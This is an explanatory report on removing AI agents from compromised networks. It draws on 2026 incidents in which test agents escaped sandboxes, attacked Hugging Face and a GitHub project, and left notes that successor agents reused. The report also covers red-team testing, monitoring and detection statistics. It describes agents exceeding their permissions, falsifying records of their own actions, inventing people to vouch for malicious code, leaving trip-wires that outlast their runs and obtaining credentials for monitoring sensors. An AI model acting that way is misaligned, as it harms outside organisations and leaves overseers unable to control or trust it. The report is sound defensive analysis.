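In August 2026, a congressional investigation found a different kind of incomplete removal. US authorities had spent years pushing three Chinese state-owned telecommunications firms out of American networks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported that the firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the country. One of their networks appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, described the findings as bipartisan.

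The authorities had acted openly against these firms, knew their names, and could in principle have inspected their equipment, yet the removal was still incomplete. Defenders looking for an intruder who is hiding have a much harder job. The firms were commercial operators, however, and their remaining equipment doesn't show that Salt Typhoon still has access to anything.

### Guidance for incidents involving AI agents

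By late 2026 several organizations had published advice on agents that get into systems they shouldn't. The most official is a list of ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published in October. The Cloud Security Alliance had released its post-mortem in late July, about two weeks after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

The Cloud Security Alliance lists three things that worked at Hugging Face: replacing credentials on a large scale, relying on infrastructure that staff replace instead of modifying in place, and using AI to help reconstruct the timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company put stricter controls on what could run on its clusters, brought in outside forensic specialists, and improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. The company also advised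 users to replace their access tokens.

Anyone who had worked through the SolarWinds eviction would recognize most of this list. Replacing credentials and rebuilding machines remove footholds whether the intruder is a person or a program, so it makes sense to keep doing both. But a company could complete every step without learning whether the agent was gone. There appears to be no official test that a removal must pass before an agent is declared eradicated, although guidance on agents is being published quickly and a test may follow.

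The older procedures also assume that getting back in takes an intruder considerable effort. An intelligence service that loses its backdoors, stolen passwords and forged tickets needs skilled people and time to start again. In its playbooks, CISA does tell agencies to plan for the intruder trying another route and to watch for new methods of access. Those precautions help defenders react to a return, but they don't help them estimate how likely one is. That estimate matters more with an agent, because it may be able to start again with a few hours of computing, and many copies can try at once.

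## Accounting for every copy of the agent and everything it left behind

CISA wrote its SolarWinds procedure for evicting Russian intelligence officers, who remained the same people afterward. Responders dealing with an AI agent also have to decide what counts as the intruder, because "the agent" can mean anything from one process on one computer to a whole set of related models.

| What "the agent" might mean | What has to stop or go | Who can do it |
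|---|---|---|
| One run | The process and any programs it started | Whoever launched it, or the owner of the machine |
| Many parallel runs | Every run, and the means of launching more | Whoever launched them |
| A checkpoint | Every running copy, and access to the stored ones | Whoever holds the weights |
| A family of related models | Every checkpoint and derivative, including any still in training | The developer, if nobody else has the weights |
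| Notes that a later run could pick up | Every message, file, account and stored instruction | The owner of each service that holds one |

### Runs and their successors

A run is one agent working on one task. Whoever launched the run can end it easily, but what the agent set up may keep working. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents had built automated "trip-wires", which sent information to the message board after the agent that made them had stopped running.

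Parallel runs are harder to deal with because no single one matters much. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. By that morning every central coordinator they had identified was gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. A responder tracking only the coordinators would have thought the problem was over, but the next day other agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package service.

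Names are also an unreliable way to identify agents. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived, chose a name that also began with PHASEONE, and later directed hundreds of others as the first agent's designated successor. The investigators initially thought PHASEONE referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was a name.

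Wijk and colleagues also had to count agents from records that the agents could affect. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, apparently as small tests. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the relevant agents' activity on the board. That is enough to understand the attack but not to list everything the agents left behind.

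Nor did everyone involved treat "the agent" as meaning the model. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was also selling to the public. It stayed in use, and Wijk and colleagues relied on it to read the transcripts, spending roughly $400,000 in free credits. (They noticed no case of it lying to them, but could not rule that out.)

Keeping the model on sale is defensible, since the agents in the tests ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If that is right, it makes more sense to define the agent as a model in a particular configuration than as the model alone. But under that definition, the agent stays removed only if nobody runs the model in the dangerous configuration again.

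### OpenAI's shutdown from 20 to 29 July

OpenAI had more control over its agents than almost any other defender would have. It owned the models and the computers they ran on, and outside advisers helped it, but it still needed at least nine days to find all the copies.

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym. This stopped the task that had led to the attack, but the models could still run on other work. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the experimental model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model to produce output) for the experimental model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which it had only just identified.

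So the inventory was still incomplete six days after the family had supposedly been shut down. OpenAI describes the extra checkpoint as "low-traffic", which suggests it was still receiving some requests. There is no sign that it did any harm, and it may have had nothing to do with the attack. But the report of 23 July was wrong on its main point, that the family had been shut down.

OpenAI does not explain what training or inference remained for the order of 25 July to stop if every workload had stopped two days earlier. The two statements may cover different kinds of work, or the order may have been a formality.

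On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype responsible. That may have been accurate about the prototype, but a reader could reasonably have concluded that nothing closely related to it was running either, which was false until at least the following day.

Checkpoints are easy to lose track of because developers save many of them during training and copy them for experiments. A search that starts with the heavily used checkpoints will find the rarely used ones last. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the "available copies" from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. These steps dealt with the copies OpenAI knew about. OpenAI also kept the weights, as two laboratories kept smallpox, so someone with enough authority could run the model again.

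It is also unclear which models count as part of a family. The agents that used the stolen signing key on 19 July ran on a relative of Astra, OpenAI's next planned release. The two had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI delayed Astra while it reviewed its safety practices, Axios reported, but did not abandon it. Wijk and colleagues also raised the possibility, which they did not investigate, that the experimental model had produced training data for other models. A model trained on such data could pick up some of the experimental model's behaviour without being listed as one of its derivatives.

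### Material left on other people's services

A second incident that July shows what can remain after someone has stopped every run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to break into them. It launched 122 runs across seven models, with internet access and without the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code.

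AISI's monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. This containment was good, and much faster than OpenAI's on 19 July. But the agents had been acting since 25 July, and ending their runs did not remove the material they had already put on GitHub.

One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left. Later agents found these and used them. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that mentions a fake bot message left "for the next AI agent to read". The message described the malicious change as approved and waiting to be added. SC Media reports that after GitHub suspended one agent's account, the agent appealed the suspension. If the appeal had succeeded, later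 agents could have used the account again.

AISI could stop its agents itself, but it needed GitHub's help to clean up after them. It told GitHub what had happened before publishing its report, and together they removed what the agents had left and warned the users the agents had contacted. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that GitHub also suspended the account an agent had created. AISI knew what to ask for because it had records of all 122 runs, which staff reviewed with automated scans and by hand. On its own, GitHub would have seen some odd accounts without knowing which were connected.

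Some of the material was beyond the reach of both. The agent had emailed the project's maintainers and sent five file transfers, and a member of the public had grown suspicious of the malicious code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI contacted the people affected but cannot delete files from their computers.

OpenAI had the same problem on a larger scale. During the Hugging Face attack, its agents used four accounts on four outside services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. They also used public sites for sharing text and capturing screenshots, and put private data in public Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI preserved the files in the storage account before removing the public ones. The order matters because what the agents left behind, such as the Hugging Face credentials in that account, is also evidence.

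A complete list of what the agents wrote probably does not exist. OpenAI estimates that the main message board held at least 95 percent of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package service. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. If 70,000 is 95 percent of the total, about 3,700 more were elsewhere in the service, not counting anything the agents exchanged on other sites.

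### Whether another model can carry on from notes

What an agent leaves behind would matter less if no other agent could use it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at AISI, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They condensed the record of the GitHub attack, up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, into a summary of the kind agents routinely use to continue long tasks. They added varying amounts of evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they had seven models resume the task from the summary, with simulated responses in place of the real internet.

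Six of the seven models often continued the attack, even where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. Two of the six had no part in the original attack and came from a different developer, OpenAI. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The researchers thought this might be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

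In this experiment, a summary was enough to carry an attack from one model to another. The conditions favoured this, since each model received the summary as a record of its own earlier work. An agent that comes across a stranger's notes on a public site has less reason to act on them, but AISI found in July that some do. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents on OpenAI's message board. All had been active for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

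Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 an explicit instruction not to attack, along with 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real. It still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Adding a warning to an agent's notes is therefore a poor substitute for deleting them.

An intruder can also leave instructions in the memory of a legitimate agent. Many agents store text that their software feeds back to the model in later sessions. If an intruder changes that text, the organisation's own agent may act on it weeks later, using permissions it is supposed to have. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, includes this under "memory and context poisoning", a category from the software-security group OWASP that covers stored material someone has corrupted and that affects an agent's later reasoning, planning or use of tools.

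A poisoned memory is a leftover that the usual eviction steps could easily miss, because it involves no stolen password or hidden program. A company might rebuild every machine and replace every credential, then restore the agent's memory along with the rest of its data. Only the agent's owner can fix this, by wiping the memory or going back to a version from before the intrusion. Wiping it loses anything useful the agent had stored, and going back to an earlier version requires knowing when the intrusion began.

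OpenAI reports that on 12 July its agents accessed a Hugging Face storage area named "moon-bot-memory". There is no public evidence that they changed anything in it. But the name suggests that it held a bot's memory, so a defender would want to compare it with an earlier copy before letting the bot read from it again.

### What a victim can and cannot stop

Hugging Face was in a much worse position than OpenAI or AISI. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They locked the agents out six days before OpenAI began stopping the test runs.

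During those six days, Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild servers, but it could not stop any of the runs or find out how many there were. It could truthfully have said that the agents had no foothold in its systems, but if it had said that they had stopped running, it would have been guessing, and the claim would have been false.

Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service and the outside storage account. When OpenAI got in touch, the two companies could match these traces and the stolen credentials. OpenAI needed the exchange too, because it could stop the models but had no control over Hugging Face's servers and could not have checked them alone. Criminals who run an agent on purpose will not contact the victim to compare evidence.

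US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. This could help a victim that knows whose model is attacking it, but Hugging Face did not know. The bill's reporting duty applies only to serious events outside structured testing, so it probably would not have covered either of the July incidents.

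An order to stop every copy would not work on a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or even count them, so nobody can truthfully claim to have stopped them all. Police might find the person running an attack and shut down the copies involved, but somebody else could start the same model the next day.

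A fresh copy is as skilled at finding a way in as an earlier one, but it knows nothing about the network and has none of the passwords the earlier copy stole. Unless it finds the earlier copy's notes, it has to learn the network and obtain passwords again. Defenders who can do nothing about the copies therefore have all the more reason to track down the notes.

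## Testing whether a capable agent could get back in

Defenders who cannot stop every copy of an agent need to know whether their network would keep a copy out. They can repeat the original attack on the repaired system to check that the weakness the agent used is fixed. They can also try to check that the network has no usable weakness at all, but they can never finish, because nobody knows how many flaws a network has, and an attacker can combine several that are harmless separately. Trying to break in can reveal a usable weakness, but it can't prove that none exists, however many attempts fail.

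### Retesting the repaired fault

OpenAI did the narrower check for the flaws its agents had exploited in the package service. It says it worked with JFrog, the service's developer, to reproduce the flaws and validate the patches. Reproducing a flaw matters because a test attack that fails on the patched version is informative only if it worked on the old one. Otherwise, the tester may have got the attack wrong. The three requests that failed after the 6 July rebuild would be better evidence if OpenAI had said that they worked before the rebuild.

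Even a perfect retest covers only a known flaw. On 8 July, agents got out of the rebuilt service through a different flaw, which retesting the old one would not have revealed.

OpenAI later removed the package service from its research sandboxes altogether, so agents there can't use it to escape, even through flaws nobody has found. But the agents still need software from somewhere, and whatever supplies it now may also have flaws.

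### Attack exercises by people

An organisation can ask a *red team*, specialists who attack a network with its owner's permission, to look for unknown routes. The team may attack without warning the staff who defend the network. In the longest exercises that CISA runs for US government agencies, its team imitates a foreign state's hackers and measures how long such hackers could stay in the network.

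In August 2026 CISA published the results of two simultaneous exercises, one at a government services organisation and one at a water utility. Its team used nearly identical methods in both (WaterISAC, *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026) and eventually took full control of both networks. The government organisation did not know it had been compromised until CISA told it (Paganini, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, 2026). The water utility's staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines offline within 10, 2 and 20 minutes (IntelFusions, *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did*, 2026).

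The utility still lost control of its network because CISA kept testing. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that after the utility's staff stopped the initial intrusion, testing continued on the assumption that an intruder was already inside. If CISA had ended the test when staff stopped the intrusion, the utility would have had an excellent result without learning that an intruder who got inside could take over everything. An organisation that has just removed an agent has particular reason to test from the inside, since a leftover password could let the next agent in.

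A successful exercise can also mislead. At the government organisation, CISA's team got in through a web application that still had its default passwords. A team that finds such an easy route has little reason to look for harder ones. If the organisation changes those passwords and stops there, it is back to fixing known weaknesses.

### Attack exercises by AI models

An AI model can do some of this testing, including the model that the defenders are worried about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends this to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Before an evaluation, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model should have no internet access and should be told to stop and report if it gets out. People should supervise it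 closely, and the exercise should ideally take place inside a second sandbox.

This avoids one weakness of human red teams, which may be more or less skilled than the agent they are standing in for. But the model may not try as hard when asked to look for an exit as it would when stuck on a task it can't complete. The method also doesn't establish how many attempts are enough. Anthropic notes that partners may run an evaluation hundreds or thousands of times, and suggests testing at length beforehand for that reason.

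The exercise also tests only the environment in which someone runs it. Anthropic had used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. But in July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems from an outside company's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open. Anthropic concedes that its earlier work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It reviewed recent evaluations of its own and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used.

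### Decoys and layers of isolation

A decoy is something planted to look useful to an intruder, such as a false password in a file of real ones. Anyone who tries it sets off an alarm. Because staff have no reason to use it, the alarm is much more likely to signal a real intruder than one triggered by an unusual login.

Decoys don't keep anyone out, and an untouched decoy is weak evidence that the intruder is gone, because the intruder may not have found it or may have recognised it. A decoy also helps only if someone acts on the alarm. A decoy among the secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July might well have caught them, but OpenAI had already received one alert by then and had not stopped the test runs.

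Layers of isolation keep intruders out, provided the layers are independent. If an agent has a one in ten chance of getting through each of two independent barriers, its chance of getting through both is one in a hundred. If both barriers depend on the same administrator password, the chance is closer to one in ten. Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. OpenAI had more than one layer, but the package service could be used to get around them.

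### What OpenAI had done by late August

OpenAI's plan for preventing another such incident includes all of these methods. It lists most of the measures under "Changes made", but its wording shows that some were unfinished when OpenAI published the plan on 26 August.

| Measure | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|
| Validate the patches for the package service with JFrog | Done |
| Remove the package service from the research sandboxes | Done |
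| Use OpenAI's own models to search key infrastructure for flaws | Done at least once |
| Run risky model code only inside virtual machines | In force |
| Put two separate layers of network isolation around that code | Described as in force |
| Limit outbound connections to a short approved list | Under way |
| Build tools for regular automated security testing | In development |
| Have AI agents attack the environment continuously | First assessments under way |
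| Add decoys, and automated probes that test the controls | Being added |

Most of the finished measures are barriers, and most of what remains is testing whether barriers work. Building the barriers first makes sense, but it meant that in August OpenAI had published little evidence of how well the new ones would hold. Its report includes no results from the search its models carried out.

In August, as part of the plan, OpenAI was still extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to cover every workload that connects a model to tools. It has since described the monitoring as universal in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its published document on that model's safety.

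### How well current models find new routes

The best public evidence that models can find routes nobody has shown them comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models in the title took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

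The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate zones, for office work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for any of the zones. AISI told the model to take administrative control of the research zone and gave it no other guidance.

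| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took about five hours (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

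A network can have a usable route that its builders didn't put there and that expert reviewers of its design didn't remove. Retesting known faults can't rule out such a route, and it no longer takes a team of specialists to demonstrate that one exists.

It is much harder to say how the same models would do against a defended network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't apply to the versions available to the public. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI system was monitoring or responding to alarms, so an intruder could fail repeatedly and set them off without anyone intervening. One of Windows' built-in protections for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September onwards.

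The mistake in the setup matters most when judging whether a removed agent could return. An error in the network's router let the models make their connections appear internal, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into any of the outer machines. An agent removed from a company's network would have to get through that outer barrier again, and the test provides little evidence of how hard that would be. The results are more relevant to a case like OpenAI's, where the agents were already running on the company's own computers, or to an agent that has a leftover login.

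Some of the differences worked against the models. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, old equipment or employees to deceive, so it probably offered fewer ways in than a real company would. AISI also thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Because of all these differences, the $168 cost and the 12 out of 12 successes can't be used to estimate what it would cost an agent to break into a real company or how likely it would be to succeed.

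Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a useful check on the AISI result. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but had no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two findings are compatible if the fully hardened targets were better protected than Zero Energy, which had a protection switched off and patches missing. A company can learn where its own network falls between Zero Energy and a fully hardened target only by testing it.

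### The supply of new weaknesses

A network that passes a test today may fail the same test next month, even if nobody has changed it, because someone has found a flaw in software it was already running. Such discoveries are coming faster. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster.

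Any one organisation is in less danger than these numbers suggest, because most of the flaws are in software it doesn't use, attackers exploit only a small share of them, and developers have already fixed the ones Horne counted. Martin adds that, at the start of November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

But a defender can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, and an agent that finds a flaw before the developer does can use it in the meantime, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service.

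A published patch protects only the machines on which it has been installed. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over a machine by adapting an attack on a flaw that had recently become public.

Most intruders can still get in through known weaknesses. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Patching and replacing passwords therefore prevent a large share of likely returns, but they are least informative about whether an agent that can work out its own route, like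 those in AISI's test, could get back in.

### What a failed attack exercise shows

Suppose a company repairs its network and has an AI agent attack it 12 times, and every attempt fails. This is decent evidence that the network is harder to enter than Zero Energy was for GPT-6.2 Astra, but weak evidence that an agent couldn't get in. An agent with a 22 percent chance of succeeding at each independent attempt would still fail all 12 times in about one exercise out of 20. An intruder with the same chance would be more than 90 percent likely to get in within ten attempts.

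A test is a worse guide to what an intruder could do when the intruder can make far more attempts than the tester, as OpenAI's agents could. If one agent in 10,000 would find a particular flaw, a test with 100 agents has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, while a run of 20,000 agents has about an 86 percent chance.

A tester also has to be as skilled as the intruder, which is difficult for most companies to arrange. Developers sell their models with safeguards that block much of what an attack requires, and give versions with reduced safeguards only to a limited group of evaluators and partners. A company that tests itself with an ordinary commercial model may therefore be using a much weaker attacker than the one it fears. At $168 a run, 100 attempts like those of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,000, so for many companies, getting access to the right model is likely to be harder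 than paying for the test.

A reassuring test result can become worthless as newer models are released, even if the network gets no weaker. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, every attack would have failed and the network would have looked secure. GPT-5.6 Sol was a current commercial model in July and one of the two that broke into Hugging Face. By December, two newer models from the same company were succeeding every time.

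Nobody seems to be good at predicting how long such a result will last. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Newer models then beat the faster projection too. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the model used in an attack exercise six months ago could handle tasks less than half as long as today's models can.

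The network also changes after a test. OpenAI points out that staff open gaps by accident, sometimes through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, and concludes that organisations should have their own AI agents attack their systems continuously. That would keep the evidence up to date, but each test would still cover only the routes its agents tried.

A failed exercise is most useful when the defenders report what they tested along with the result. A manager can learn roughly which intruders the network can resist from a statement such as "GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, made 100 attempts of up to 48 hours from an employee's laptop in the first week of December, and none succeeded", but not from "We tested the defences and they held".

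### Making a return slow and visible

A defender could reply that a network only has to delay the agent long enough for someone to notice and stop it. OpenAI argues for several overlapping, independent controls on the grounds that agents would have to get around all of them at once.

Layered controls help far more when each attempt to cross one alerts somebody who can stop the next attempt. If nobody responds, an agent can beat the controls one at a time. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had already broken out of its sandbox. This was a very clear warning, but there is no sign that anyone intervened, and the agent had time to look for another way out.

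With that addition, the argument is a good one. The fastest successful run against Zero Energy took about five hours, and the median for the better model was more than 15 hours, while the water utility's staff isolated machines within 20 minutes of CISA's attack. The comparison is rough, because staff can only respond to something they have detected, and CISA's team used human methods. But a defender who detects an agent early in a 15-hour attack has plenty of time to cut it off. OpenAI took hours to begin stopping its test runs on 19 July. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

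Irregular's results are also somewhat encouraging, because they show models getting better at breaking in but not noticeably better at hiding. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 percent on evading detection, up from 51. The next model could be better at evasion, and even a 52 percent score means that evasion often works.

An agent may also attack the monitoring system. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool, and an intruder who controls a sensor may be able to stop it from sending alerts. An absence of alerts is therefore reassuring only if someone has recently checked that the monitoring still works, which is one purpose of the automated probes that OpenAI was adding in August.

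## How much a search that finds nothing is worth

After removing an agent, defenders search the network for anything they missed. If they find nothing, the value of that result depends on the search's surveillance sensitivity, which is how likely it was to find a surviving agent if there was one. CISA's procedures for removing intruders don't require this number. People who eradicate pests and livestock diseases calculate it routinely, and they developed most of the methods for doing so.

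Pest controllers in New Zealand search for surviving animals with cameras, tracking tunnels and cards that record bite marks. According to Landcare Research's *Knowing when to walk away*, they calculate the sensitivity of the whole network of devices from where the devices are, how long they have been out, how well they detect the species, and how large the animal's home range is, since an animal that travels further passes more devices. A running agent that opens files and logs in to machines is like a wide-ranging animal in that it has many chances to be detected, but detectors that wait for activity won't find a stolen password sitting in a text file.

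### Repeated looks with one detector

Suppose a detector has probability p of finding the intruder each time it looks. It misses with probability 1 − p. If the looks are independent, it misses n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it finds the intruder at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each look has a probability p = 0.3 of success, the chance that at least one of n looks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 83 percent for five looks and 97 percent for ten. Hauser, Garrard and Moore's *Estimating detection rates and probabilities* uses this formula for searches made up of separate visits or traps. For a continuous search it uses 1 − e^(−λx), where x is the time spent searching and λ is the average number of detections per unit of time.

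The worked example is serrated tussock, an invasive grass that is hard to tell from native Australian grasses when it isn't flowering. Observers surveyed 16 one-hectare plots near Melbourne for 90 minutes at a time. In plots where the grass was known to grow, they missed it in 35 percent of surveys. Under favourable conditions, an experienced observer took 33 minutes on average to find it, a rate of 1.82 detections an hour, so a 60-minute search had an 84 percent chance of finding it. Less experienced observers took 53 minutes on average, and the same formula gives them about a 68 percent chance. If both kinds of observer searched a plot for an hour and found nothing, the experienced observer's report would be better evidence that the grass was absent.

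The formulas most often go wrong because they assume that looks are independent. Looking again helps if the detector missed the intruder through bad luck, but not if it can't see that intruder at all. The table compares a detector with a 30 percent chance of finding any intruder on each look with one that has a 37.5 percent chance against four intruders in five and no chance against the fifth.

| Number of looks | Same chance against every intruder | One intruder in five is invisible |
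|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |

The two detectors perform identically on the first scan. A team that used the flawed one and assumed its scans were independent would conclude after 20 clean scans that a survivor was almost impossible, but all 20 scans would miss one survivor in five.

### Combining different detectors

Defenders usually have several ways of searching. Suppose a log scanner has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a network monitor has a sensitivity of 0.7. If they are independent, both miss with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so their combined sensitivity is 0.94.

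If the network monitor detects only intruders that the log scanner also detects, it adds nothing and the combined sensitivity is 0.8. This could happen if both tools rely on the same records and the intruder doesn't appear in them. If each tool instead detects every intruder the other misses, the combined sensitivity is 1. So individual sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.7 establish only that the combined sensitivity is between 0.8 and 1. To narrow that range, defenders have to know why each tool misses some intruders.

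Searches that work in stages behave differently. If a quick automated scan picks out suspicious records and a careful reviewer reads only those, the reviewer can't find anything the scan missed. If each stage catches 90 percent of what it should among the records that reach it, their combined sensitivity is 81 percent.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted targets

These calculations need a value for p, and Hauser and colleagues note that many published studies take theirs from expert opinion or pick a number for illustration. They recommend estimating p with an experiment instead, by putting known targets in the search area and counting how many the searchers find.

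Researchers tested how well people could find orange hawkweed, an invasive plant, on a two-hectare site in the Australian Alps. They planted 70 potted hawkweeds in 34 groups and sent 12 people involved in managing the weed to look for them, each for about an hour and a half. The best searcher detected every group they came across, while the worst detected 9 percent. The researchers estimated that people detected clusters at about three times the rate of single plants.

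Even this experiment probably overstated how well people search, because the greenhouse plants were larger and healthier than wild ones, and so easier to identify. People may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

CISA's optional exercise of imitating the intruder's methods amounts to planting a target in a network, and it probably has the same bias. A security team can imitate only methods it knows about, and defenders are more likely to detect those than a method an agent has just invented.

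### How small an infestation the search must find

A search that would certainly detect a thousand infected farms might easily miss a single infected farm. Sensitivity therefore depends on how much there is to find, and has no definite value until someone specifies that amount.

Under the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised among doctors in 1983, if n trials produce no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The rule comes from finding the rate p that would produce no events in n trials only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p close to 3/n once n is above about 30.

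Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, inspects 300 chosen at random, and finds them all clean. By the rule of three, up to about 100 of its machines, or 1 percent, could be compromised. If only one machine were compromised, the inspectors would have had a 3 percent chance of picking it.

The rule also has conditions that are easy to break:

- The trials have to be independent and have the same chance of an event.
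- They have to represent the whole population, so inspecting the 300 easiest machines to reach doesn't count.
- The inspector has to recognise an event when there is one. If inspectors spot only half of compromised machines, the limit doubles to about 2 percent.

Veterinary authorities choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection that a search is meant to detect. A Danish example shows how much depends on this choice. In 2005, Danish abattoirs supplied 25,332 blood samples from 3,528 pig herds, and none contained antibodies to classical swine fever, a contagious viral disease. Martin and colleagues (2007) calculated the sensitivity of one month of this testing, assuming that 5 percent of the animals in any infected herd would have antibodies.

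| Share of herds infected | Chance that one month's testing would detect it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 18% |

The authorities have to fix the design prevalence before they see the results. Otherwise they could report the sensitivity of the same search as 86 percent or 18 percent, whichever suited them. Even at 18 percent, the lowest figure, 12 independent monthly searches have a combined sensitivity of about 91 percent.

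For an agent, the smallest amount that matters is usually a single foothold, because one working administrator key can be enough to take over a network. Random sampling is therefore a poor method, and defenders have to check nearly everything. A missed foothold may also stay the same size, whereas a veterinarian can count on a missed infection either dying out or spreading until it is easier to find. The signing key that OpenAI's agents stole on 13 July was still a single key when other agents used it six days later.

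### Scenario trees

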